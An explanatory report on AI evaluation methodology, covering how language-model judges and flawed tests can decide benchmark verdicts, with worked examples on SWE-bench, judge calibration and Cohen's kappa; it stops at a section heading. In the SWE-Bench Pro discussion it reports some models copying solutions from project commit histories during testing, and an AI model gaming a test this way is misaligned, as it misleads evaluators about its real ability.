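# Detecting when proxy judgments decide the verdict of an AI evaluation

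## What it means for a proxy to decide a verdict

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and scores the results to inform a decision, such as whether to release a new version or which of two models to buy. Some of the scoring can be mechanical. For example, a program can run the code that the system wrote or check a database for a flight booking. But people also want clear explanations and tactful replies, which these checks can't measure, so evaluators often ask a second language model to grade them. The overall score then combines both kinds of evidence and rarely shows which kind determined the decision.

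*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), warns that automated grading can draw evaluators toward measuring whatever a machine scores easily instead of what they set out to measure. It asks evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

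### Checks, judgments and verdicts

A *verified check* is a check whose outcome follows from a procedure tied to the fact in question. Running code against tests is a common example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, does this. An AI agent has to fix a reported problem in a Python project, and the fix passes only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

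A *proxy judgment* is a score or label that stands in for the fact. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A language model, called the *judge*, reads the conversation and marks it against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, including whether the agent showed empathy. The refund can also be verified from the company's records, which show whether the money was paid back.

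The *verdict* is the conclusion that people use the evaluation to reach. In the refund case, it might be that the agent is fit to deal with customers. Other verdicts are that one system is better than another, or that a model is above or below a threshold.

Software and people can both produce proxy judgments as well as verified ones. A program that gives long answers extra points, on the theory that long answers are thorough, produces proxy judgments, and so does an engineer who skims ten replies and likes them. Verified checks can also be wrong. Anthropic mentions a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. That grader checked the right fact but compared it too strictly. Somebody can find that fault by reading the grader's code and output, whereas an error in how a judge assesses empathy is harder to find.

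### How to describe a judge's errors

To find out how often a judge errs, an evaluator needs to compare its judgments with *trusted labels*. A trusted label is the best available determination of the truth for one output, usually the considered decision of a person who knows the subject. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for one that is free of error. A trusted label is a reference standard in this sense, so it can be wrong.

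Outputs that carry both a trusted label and the judge's own verdict form a *calibration sample*, and two figures come out of it. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes. *Specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate them with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.7. It rejects one good answer in ten and lets through three bad answers in ten. The share of answers it approves is therefore

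approval rate = sensitivity × share good + (1 − specificity) × share bad.

If half of a system's answers are good, this judge approves 60% of all its answers, made up of 45% that are good and 15% that are bad. If 90% are good, it approves 84%. The approval rate therefore overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. An evaluator who knows the judge's two error rates can reverse the calculation to get the true share from the approval rate.

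That proviso is hard to meet because a test's sensitivity and specificity can vary. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that in medicine, error rates differ across settings depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had. A judge's error rates can also change when the answers come from a different system.

### Combination rules

A *combination rule* turns the results of several checks into one verdict. A weighted sum gives each component a fixed share of the total, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, a review done partly by a language model makes up 20% of the score. An all-must-pass rule fails an output if any component fails it. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents, uses this rule for its process grade, which requires a pass from both a rule check and a judge. The judge can therefore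 fail an output that passed the rule check, but cannot pass one that failed it. A judge can also run after the other checks. As a tie-breaker, it chooses between outputs that the checks rate equally. As an override, it can reverse their results, as in *StudyBench* (2026), where a judge re-examines every answer that the rules reject.

The harm a poor judge does depends both on the judge and on the rule for when its choice decides the answer. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) let a small judge model choose freely among four candidate answers to each of 30 questions. It was right 10% of the time, against 20% for a majority vote among the candidates. They then let the judge override the majority only when its own choice appeared word for word in the supplied documents and the majority's did not. Accuracy rose to 26.7%. Thirty questions is a very small sample,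 and the stricter rule also allowed some answers derived in a separate step, so not all of the gain can come from restricting the judge. Still, the judge was the same in both runs, and its accuracy alone would not have predicted either result.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company has to choose between two assistants, System A and System B. It gives both systems tasks that programs can check, and it has a judge approve or reject each system's answers to open-ended questions. The program-checked tasks count for 60% of the overall score and the judge's decisions for 40%.

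| | Tested tasks passed | Open-ended answers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 60% | 66.0 |
| System B | 66% | 70% | 67.6 |

B wins by 1.6 points, although A did better on everything that was verified. A's 4-point lead on the tests is worth 2.4 points in the total, while B's 10-point lead with the judge is worth 4.0. If B's lead with the judge were 6 points, the two systems would tie, and if it were any smaller, A would win.

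### Two kinds of dependence

The claim that B won "because of the judge" can mean two things. The first is arithmetical, that the verdict would change without the proxy. Here it would, since A wins 70 to 66 on the tests alone. Anyone with the component scores and the combination rule can work this out without knowing whether the judge is any good. The same arithmetic applies to a single output, where a *deciding check* is a check that would change the verdict if its result alone changed.

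The other question, which is evidential, is whether the proxy's known error could change the verdict. For A and B, this depends on whether the judge's errors could account for more than 4 of the 10 points by which B leads on open-ended answers, which nobody can determine without a calibration sample. If the errors could account for that much, the verdict is *proxy-decided*, meaning that it would change if the proxy judgments took other values that are plausible given their measured error.

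The two questions can have different answers. If careful measurement put B's true lead on open-ended answers somewhere between 8 and 12 points, the verdict would still depend arithmetically on the judge's scores, but the judge's error could not overturn it. The reverse case is easier to miss. Suppose the judge had approved 65% of the answers from each system. A would win with or without the judge's scores, and an evaluator who deleted them and saw the same winner might conclude that the judge did not matter. But B should have won if its answers were really better by more than 6 points and the judge's scores missed the difference.

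Deleting the judge's scores also narrows the company's question. The tests cover tasks with checkable results, and the judge covers the open-ended questions. If customers care about both, A's win on the tests alone doesn't fully answer the original question.

A comparison depends most on whether the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. Lee and colleagues' equation implies that when sensitivity and specificity are the same for A and B, the gap in approval rates equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That factor lies between 0 and 1 for an imperfect judge that is better than chance, so apart from sampling noise, the gap shrinks but the systems keep the same order. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both systems, approval rates of 60% for A and 70% for B mean that 50% of A's answers and about 67% of B's are truly good,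 so B's true lead is larger than the approval rates suggest.

The judge might instead be more lenient with B, passing 50% of B's bad answers but only 30% of A's. The approval rates would still be 60% and 70%, and the table above would be the same, but each system would give good answers exactly half the time. If the total used these true shares instead of the approval rates, A would win by 62.0 to 59.6.

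Real judges can be this uneven. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. On biology, the factor (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. At zero, a judge's approval carries no information. On mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the same judge's approval rates differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction. If an error of that size favored B, correcting it would be enough to overturn B's win.

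### When the proxy decides and is right

A proxy-decided verdict can still be correct. The judge may have noticed a real difference that the tests could not measure, and B may be the better assistant. The term "proxy-decided" describes the evidence behind a verdict, and better evidence may confirm that verdict.

Sometimes the verified check is weaker than the proxy judge. Programs that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with a key seldom accept a wrong answer, but according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, they accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct ones. They reject the rest mostly because the answers are in an unexpected form. A judge that overrules a rejection therefore has a fair chance of being right. In *StudyBench*, the judge accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 answers that the rules had rejected. We can't conclude from this count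 that the judge was right, since *StudyBench* treats the judge's acceptance as the truth, but it shows that overrides can change many verdicts.

A result can also depend heavily on a judge and still agree with the verified evidence. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on office-style computer tasks in which other AI agents supply false or outdated information. A judge scored 65.1% of the checks and code scored the rest. The models' rankings on the two sets of checks matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90, and replacing the judge with either of two others barely changed the order. This is good evidence for the broad ranking but weaker evidence for the order of any two closely ranked models, because neighbors can swap places without much effect on the correlation. The two replacement judges were also among the models tested.

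Clinical trials have faced the same problem for longer. A trial often combines several outcomes into one composite, and a soft outcome can decide the result. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024) discusses TRILUMINATE, a trial of a procedure to repair a leaking heart valve. Its composite included death, valve surgery, hospitalization for heart failure and quality of life, and the result favored the procedure. Most of the difference came from quality of life, while deaths and hospitalizations did not differ. Patients knew which treatment they had received, which could have biased their quality-of-life ratings.

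A reader in the first year had good reason to doubt the result. *Heart failure hospitalizations and clinical outcomes* reports that at two years, patients who had the procedure were hospitalized for heart failure 0.19 times a year, against 0.26 in the comparison group. This more objective outcome favored the procedure, as the early quality-of-life scores had. Those scores may still have been biased, and a doctor's decision to admit a patient is also partly subjective. But a reader who had rejected the first verdict because a subjective measure decided it would have rejected a conclusion that later gained support.

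### The order of work

To find out whether B deserves its win, the company should check the tests first, because a faulty test can give either system undeserved points that studying the judge won't reveal. It should then measure the judge against trusted labels, separately for A's answers and B's, since an average over both would hide the kind of leniency that reversed the result above. With error rates for the tests and the judge, the company can work out which of them decided the result, first on each item and then in the total. After that, it can correct the judged scores for known error and report the corrected comparison with the remaining uncertainty. It may have to report that the evidence does not separate A from B.

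## Test the checks that are called verified

In the invented example, B beats A by only 1.6 points, so a small fault in the tests could reverse the verdict. Suppose the tests wrongly failed A on 3% of the tasks and never wrongly failed B. A's pass rate should then have been 73% instead of 70%, and A would win 67.8 to 67.6.

### List what stands behind each score

The company should start by reading its grading code and listing every component that can change a score. For each component, it should record the kind of evidence supplied, who wrote the tests or answer key, and the software version and settings used. Components that are easy to miss can include a model that extracts the final answer from a long reply before a program compares it with the key, or a judge that runs only when the comparison fails, as in *StudyBench*.

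| Component | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The output meets a written specification for every input | The specification omits or misstates a requirement |
| Execution against tests | The output passes these tests | The tests demand too little or too much |
| Match to a reference answer | The answer agrees with the key under a fixed rule | The key is wrong, or the rule rejects another correct form |
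| Match decided by a model | A model considers the answer equivalent to the key | The key is wrong, or the model misreads the answer |
| Rubric score | A grader considers the written criteria met | The grader errs, or the criteria miss something important |
| Heuristic | The output has some feature, such as length | Poor outputs can have the feature too |
| Opinion | One person or model likes the output | Other people would disagree |

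Proofs, test runs and fixed-rule matches count as verified checks only for the claim in the middle column. If the company treats a test pass as evidence that code is ready to ship, the pass becomes a proxy judgment, because it stands in for a fact the test did not establish.

Passing the tests doesn't even establish that a patch fixes the reported bug, because tests can't cover every input. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built around machine-checked proofs of software fixes, used an automated auditor to examine patches that had passed every SWE-bench Verified test. For each patch, the auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the original human fix would pass. It succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. Some of those patches may still be valid, because a new test can enforce an arbitrary choice in the human fix. A formal proof shows that a patch meets its specification on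 every input, but it doesn't cover requirements that the specification omits.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results on SWE-bench Verified with the decisions of maintainers, who choose which changes enter an open-source project. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 of the 500 tasks. A maintainer either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

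METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers, who did not know which patches these were, accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all of the human patches pass the tests. After the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

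Dividing by 0.68 treats the maintainers as a judge that accepts 68% of good patches (a sensitivity of 0.68) and no bad ones (a specificity of 1). If they do accept some bad patches, the adjusted acceptance rates are too high and the true gap is wider.

METR's intervals also leave out uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, sampling error alone gives the baseline a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The two published gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had their patches accepted on about 23%. A baseline of 54% would therefore shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and a baseline of 80% would widen it to about 29. The gap stays above zero across that range, but its size is less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests.

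The maintainers' decisions are noisy judgments too. They turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, although they rated those patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Many refusals must have been over finishing details, where reviewers' tastes differ. The adjusted gap also varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect a strict project or a strict reviewer. But strictness about details doesn't explain the whole result. When METR counted every patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a pass, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

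Some rejections concerned style or project conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. In other cases, the maintainer found that the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code, which are faults the tests were meant to catch but missed. An evaluator should count only the second group when judging whether the tests work, but both groups when estimating how much work the patches would save a project.

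METR states several limits. The maintainers worked on old issues, without the automated tests and style checks they normally see. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

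METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR had not selected the 31 patches at random, and audits that looked for overly strict tests have found many more.

### What broken tasks do to a score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

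The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced one way of writing the fix. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the description. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

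OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the 500 would be flawed, which is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated for the full set.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also draws its tasks from the history of real projects, as a replacement. It retracted that advice in July after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents that could read the code and run tests then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, labeling 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five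 engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither process examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count excludes any flaws there.

Besides overly strict tests, OpenAI found prompts that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The human reviewers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Low coverage may be harder to notice, since an incomplete patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

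A broken task can lower a score if its tests are so strict that they reject correct work, or raise it if they are so weak that they accept incomplete work. The best model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at most 73% are sound, so that model must have passed some of the broken ones.

It may have done so because the tests were weak, or because it had learned details that the prompt left out. In the February audit, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. On such a task, a model trained on the fix can outscore a model that programs better but wasn't trained on it. Models can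 also find the fix during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

If every system lost points on the same tasks, strict tests would lower all the scores without changing the ranking. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how far this is from true. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models thought that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. Among tasks that earlier evidence had clearly classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

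Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading submissions. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed. If all the passing patches were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

But loosening any test lets more patches through, whether or not the original was unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case that the original test was right to cover, so the gain of 33 to 60 tasks is an upper limit. This audit of verified checks also depends on proxy judgments itself, because it relies on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, both as a judge and as the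 editor of the tests.

Tests that wrongly accept bad patches have received less attention. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the original screening of SWE-bench Verified measured only whether tests wrongly reject valid ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write patches that passed the existing tests but contained a deliberate fault, and then write new tests to catch the fault. Of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading submissions that had passed the original tests, 2,184 failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

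Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the added tests required details of the original human fix, the same fault OpenAI found in the old tests. They corrected those tests before computing the figures above. If they had left the 53 tasks out altogether, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the share of tasks with problematic tests, 53 in 500, doesn't show what share of good patches the new tests would reject.

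The two studies suggest that the errors partly cancel in an average score. Stronger tests lowered the leading submissions' scores by 14.6 points on average, and looser tests would raise the median submission's score by at most 9 points. So a benchmark's average can look about right while many of its individual results are wrong. The errors may not cancel when systems are compared, because they fall on different tasks for different systems. For A and B, the company should inspect a sample of passes and failures from each system and count the test faults separately for each.

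### Test a checker with answers whose truth is known

Reviewing tasks by hand is slow. When a check compares an answer with a key, an evaluator can instead construct cases that need no review. The evaluator can rewrite the correct answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a space or turning 1/3 into 12/36. If the checker rejects the new version, it has made an error. The evaluator can also change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, and see whether the checker accepts the result.

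In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used both methods on four common checkers for mathematical answers. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts, using 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of change, and counted a rejection as an error only if the checker's stated scope included that kind of answer.

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the correct rewrites they were supposed to handle. The two lowest figures, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from the same software library with different settings. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the full set of rewrites, partly because one isn't meant to read mathematical typesetting. But people who publish scores seldom say which setting they used, so a reader could mistake the effect of a setting for a difference between models.

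With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. For example, the library accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a period. A team could prevent many of these errors by cleaning up the spacing and punctuation in answers before comparing them.

One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it passed an answer *x* against a key *g* whenever

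|*x* − *g*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*g*|.

An answer that is off by one meets this condition when the key is 10,000 or more. The checker accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with keys in that range and none with smaller keys. Its average error rate on off-by-one answers, 16%, does not reveal this pattern. The tolerance is wrong for a count, though it might suit a physical measurement. An evaluator who tested only keys below 10,000 would miss the problem.

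The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites, usually because it could not parse them, and accepted all the others. An evaluator should record missing verdicts separately. If the grading software counts them as zeros, the system being tested loses credit for correct answers. If it drops those items, the score covers fewer tasks than it appears to.

Xin did not estimate how much any model's score would change. Real models don't produce these variants in equal proportions, and a model that never ends its answers with a period would lose nothing to that fault. A formatting fault can therefore favor one system. If A tends to end its answers with a period and B doesn't, the checker will penalize A for its punctuation. The company can check whether this happens by applying the rewrites that match each system's habits.

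Constructed cases also work for code, though the correct result for each case is less certain. The original faulty program and fixes with a planted fault should fail the tests, while the accepted fix and correct fixes written differently should pass. Adding one to a number always changes the answer, but a planted fault may not break the program, so somebody has to decide whether it does. Yu and colleagues left this to a majority vote of three language models.

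### Hardened checks and the limits of agreement

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) builds this kind of testing into a benchmark for AI agents that use websites. The benchmark has 231 goals, such as finding a fact or ordering a product, and runs each on six versions of a site that imitate different periods of web design. Fixed rules grade 229 of the goals, and a judge grades the other two, which are subjective.

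The rules first remove differences in capitalization, spacing, accents and punctuation. They match whole words, so "10" does not match inside "100", and they treat "thirteen" and "13th" as the same number. If a rule is malformed or the grading software fails, the program reports an error instead of scoring the agent zero.

For each goal, a language model drafted a rule along with three correct answers in different wordings and three plausible wrong ones. A second model then looked for answers the rule would grade incorrectly, and Ishmam and Marino reviewed the cases the models flagged. Finally, a program ran every rule. Each rule had to accept the reference answer and the three correct alternatives, and reject the three wrong answers and the reference answers to other goals. The last requirement catches rules so loose that almost anything passes. The process also exposed five mistakes in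 the reference answers.

Ishmam and Marino report that the finished rules agree with a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the runs came from a "teacher" agent that produced training examples for other models and had received both the expected answer and a plan that people had refined. The judge passed 757 of the teacher's 768 runs, so a checker that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the judge 98.57% of the time.

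The comparison therefore contains at most 11 runs that the judge failed, which is too few to show how well the rules catch wrong answers. Agents that have seen the expected answer also tend to repeat its wording, so the rules may reject more correct answers from agents that haven't seen it. And because the judge and the rules use the same reference answers, a mistake in a reference answer can lead both to the same wrong result. Agreement with people is better evidence, and the judge matched human reviewers on 98.5% of 200 randomly sampled runs. But that figure doesn't test the rules, and how much it shows about the judge also depends on how many of the 200 runs were failures.

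The constructed wrong answers are stronger evidence for the rules than the 99.87%, because every goal with a rule has at least three answers that the rule must reject. But a model generated them, so they may miss some of the ways real agents fail. To check for those failures, an evaluator can have people label real answers from each system, half that the rules passed and half that they failed.

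## Measure the judge against trusted labels

B won because the judge approved 70% of its open-ended answers and only 60% of A's. To check whether those rates are accurate, the company needs trusted labels for a calibration sample.

### Which answers to label

The company should draw one sample from A's answers in this evaluation and another from B's. A public set of graded answers would cost less, but it would measure the judge on other systems' answers. Fiedler's biology results showed that the same judge can be useful on one model's answers and nearly useless on another's.

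The sample also has to include answers that the judge rejected. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of A's answers are good. Out of 100 answers from A, the judge then approves 60:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rejected | 5 | 35 | 40 |

Someone who labels only the 60 approved answers will find that 75% of them are good, but can't calculate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because both depend on the bottom row. As far as this person knows, the 40 rejected answers could all be bad or all be good, so A's true share of good answers could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If 45 of B's 70 approved answers are good, as in the earlier case of the lenient judge, B's true share could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. These ranges overlap, so the company couldn't rank the two systems on that evidence.

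Checking only a judge's rejections misses the work it wrongly passes. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on steps from real research projects, and a judge marks each result against a checklist. While building a task, its author checks that the agent really missed every item the judge failed. This catches wrongful failures, but the check for wrongful passes relies on constructed cases. The judge has to score an empty submission near zero and a fabricated one clearly below real attempts. A judge could do both and still pass a lot of work that is only half right.

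Labeling equal numbers of approved and rejected answers gives the company plenty of each, but it then has to weight the counts. Suppose it labels 200 approved and 200 rejected answers from A. At the rates in the table, it finds 150 good answers among the approved ones and 25 among the rejected ones. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 150/175, or 86%, and a specificity of 175/225, or 78%. Both are wrong because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only 40% of A's answers. Counting each approved answer as 0.6 and each rejected answer as 0.4 gives the true values, a sensitivity of 90/(90 + 10), or 90%, and a specificity of 70/(70 + 30), or 70%.

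The number of bad answers in the sample limits how precisely the company can measure specificity. In the first section, a specificity of 0.7 on A's answers and 0.5 on B's was enough to overturn B's win. With 50 bad answers from each system, a measured difference of 20 points has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. With 200 from each, the margin is about 9 points.

Published samples are often small by this standard. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems recognize and respond to physical risks, has a well-balanced sample. Experts labeled 144 items as passes and 156 as failures in one part, and 49 as passes and 51 as failures in the other. In the smaller part, the best judge, GPT-5, wrongly passed 3 of the 51 failures (5.9%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

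### How to label them

Labelers should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the system that wrote the answer. If they know the judge approved an answer, they may approve it when they are unsure, and the measured agreement will then partly reflect deference to the judge.

At least two people should label each answer independently before discussing it. In *EmbodiSafety*, two experts did this and then resolved their disagreements to produce the final labels. The benchmark reports agreement between their initial labels, which is the useful figure because the experts agreed on every final label.

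If the labelers disagree too much, their labels can't serve as a standard for the judge. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators classified the same 90 items in a test of systems that propose research questions in astronomy. They chose the same label only 41% to 44% of the time. Two frontier models from different companies agreed on 67 of the 90 items (74%), which on its own would have made the labels look fairly reliable. One of the two humans was not an expert, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the paper concludes that the categories themselves need redesigning. It proposes fewer labels with checkable criteria, and a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a judge against them.

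Overall agreement can also hide poor performance on a single question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compares two judges with 320 human labels of how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Each judge matched about 82% of the labels. Both did worst on the question of what happened to the disputed claim, which was also where the human annotators agreed least. A stronger judge might not help there, because the instructions may be unclear.

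### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by accident. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

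Lin and colleagues had two judges, one a DeepSeek model and the other a Qwen model, mark the same checklist items, which produced 9,874 pairs of verdicts:

| | Qwen passes | Qwen fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek passes | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek fails | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agreed on 8,043 + 1,116 = 9,159 items, so p_o is 0.928. DeepSeek passed 82.1% of the items and Qwen passed 88.0%. Independent judges with those pass rates would both pass 0.821 × 0.880 = 72.3% of items and both fail 0.179 × 0.120 = 2.1%, so p_e is 0.744. Kappa is therefore (0.928 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or about 0.72.

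Most of the items the judges agreed on were ones they both passed. Of the 1,831 items that at least one judge failed, both failed only 61%. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, DeepSeek failed the item and Qwen passed it. Kappa doesn't show which judge is stricter. An evaluator needs to know this because a stricter judge gives the same work lower scores.

These numbers don't show which judge is right. Qwen may have missed 648 real faults, or DeepSeek may have reported 648 faults that don't exist. Lin and colleagues therefore name human labels as the next step.

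Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took majority votes from panels of 5 to 17 judges on five benchmarks and found that the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Some of those benchmarks use debatable human preferences as the truth, but the majority of a 17-judge panel was also wrong on 23% of items in MMLU, a set of exam questions with known answers. Ba and colleagues point out that models share training data and stylistic habits, so several judges can make the same mistake.

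Finding out which of two judges is better takes fewer labels if the evaluator labels only the items on which they disagree. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) does this with two judges that rank attempts to reproduce published findings. People sided with the newer judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which was not a statistically significant majority (p = 0.109). This method can't measure how often either judge is right overall, because it leaves out the items that both got wrong.

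Kappa also has a weakness: it changes with the share of good answers, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. When half of the answers are good, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 agrees with the truth 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0.60. When 90% are good, its raw agreement rises to 88% but its kappa falls to 0.47. An evaluator who compares the judge's kappa on A with its kappa on B could therefore mistake a difference between the systems for a difference in the judging.

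### Why accuracy depends on the mix of answers

A judge's accuracy is its raw agreement with trusted labels, so it depends on the mix too:

accuracy = share good × sensitivity + share bad × specificity.

This does the most damage when nearly all of the test outputs are flawed, as they tend to be when evaluators build a test set by planting faults. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. A judge graded them with a model-written rubric that included requirements absent from the task. It passed 2 of the 36 correct reports (5.6%) and failed 71 of the 72 flawed ones (98.6%).

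On a set that is 90% flawed, this judge would be 89% accurate, since 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.9 × 98.6 = 89.3. On a balanced set it would be 52% accurate. A program that rejected everything would score 90% on the first set and 50% on the second. The factor (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.04, so the judge's approval carries almost no information. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting both sensitivity and specificity, or their average, because these don't change with the proportion of flawed items.

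When one label is rare, a judge can be fairly accurate overall and still miss every output with that label. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge matched the author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of outputs but found none of the 11 that the author had marked as risky. Labeling every output as free of risk would have matched 79.6%. The judge had also received the author's description of the expected behavior for each item, so a judge without that help might do worse.

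When there are more than two labels, an evaluator should measure agreement separately for each one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares an automated judge's labels with one person's for 105 model responses, and they match on 72 (69%). The judge agreed with the person on 35 of the 38 responses the person labeled as compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 labeled as safe help. The judge's count of safe-help responses is therefore a very poor substitute for the person's, though with only one rater we can't tell which of them was mistaken.

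A judge's overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one kind of task. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked a judge to pick the better answer in each of 485 pairs. Its overall result cleared the 75% threshold they had set in advance. Yet under a strict prompt, it picked the right answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested precise instruction-following, with ties counted as misses. If B's advantage lay in following instructions, the judge's overall accuracy would give little reason to trust its verdict.

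### Whether the judge notices what matters

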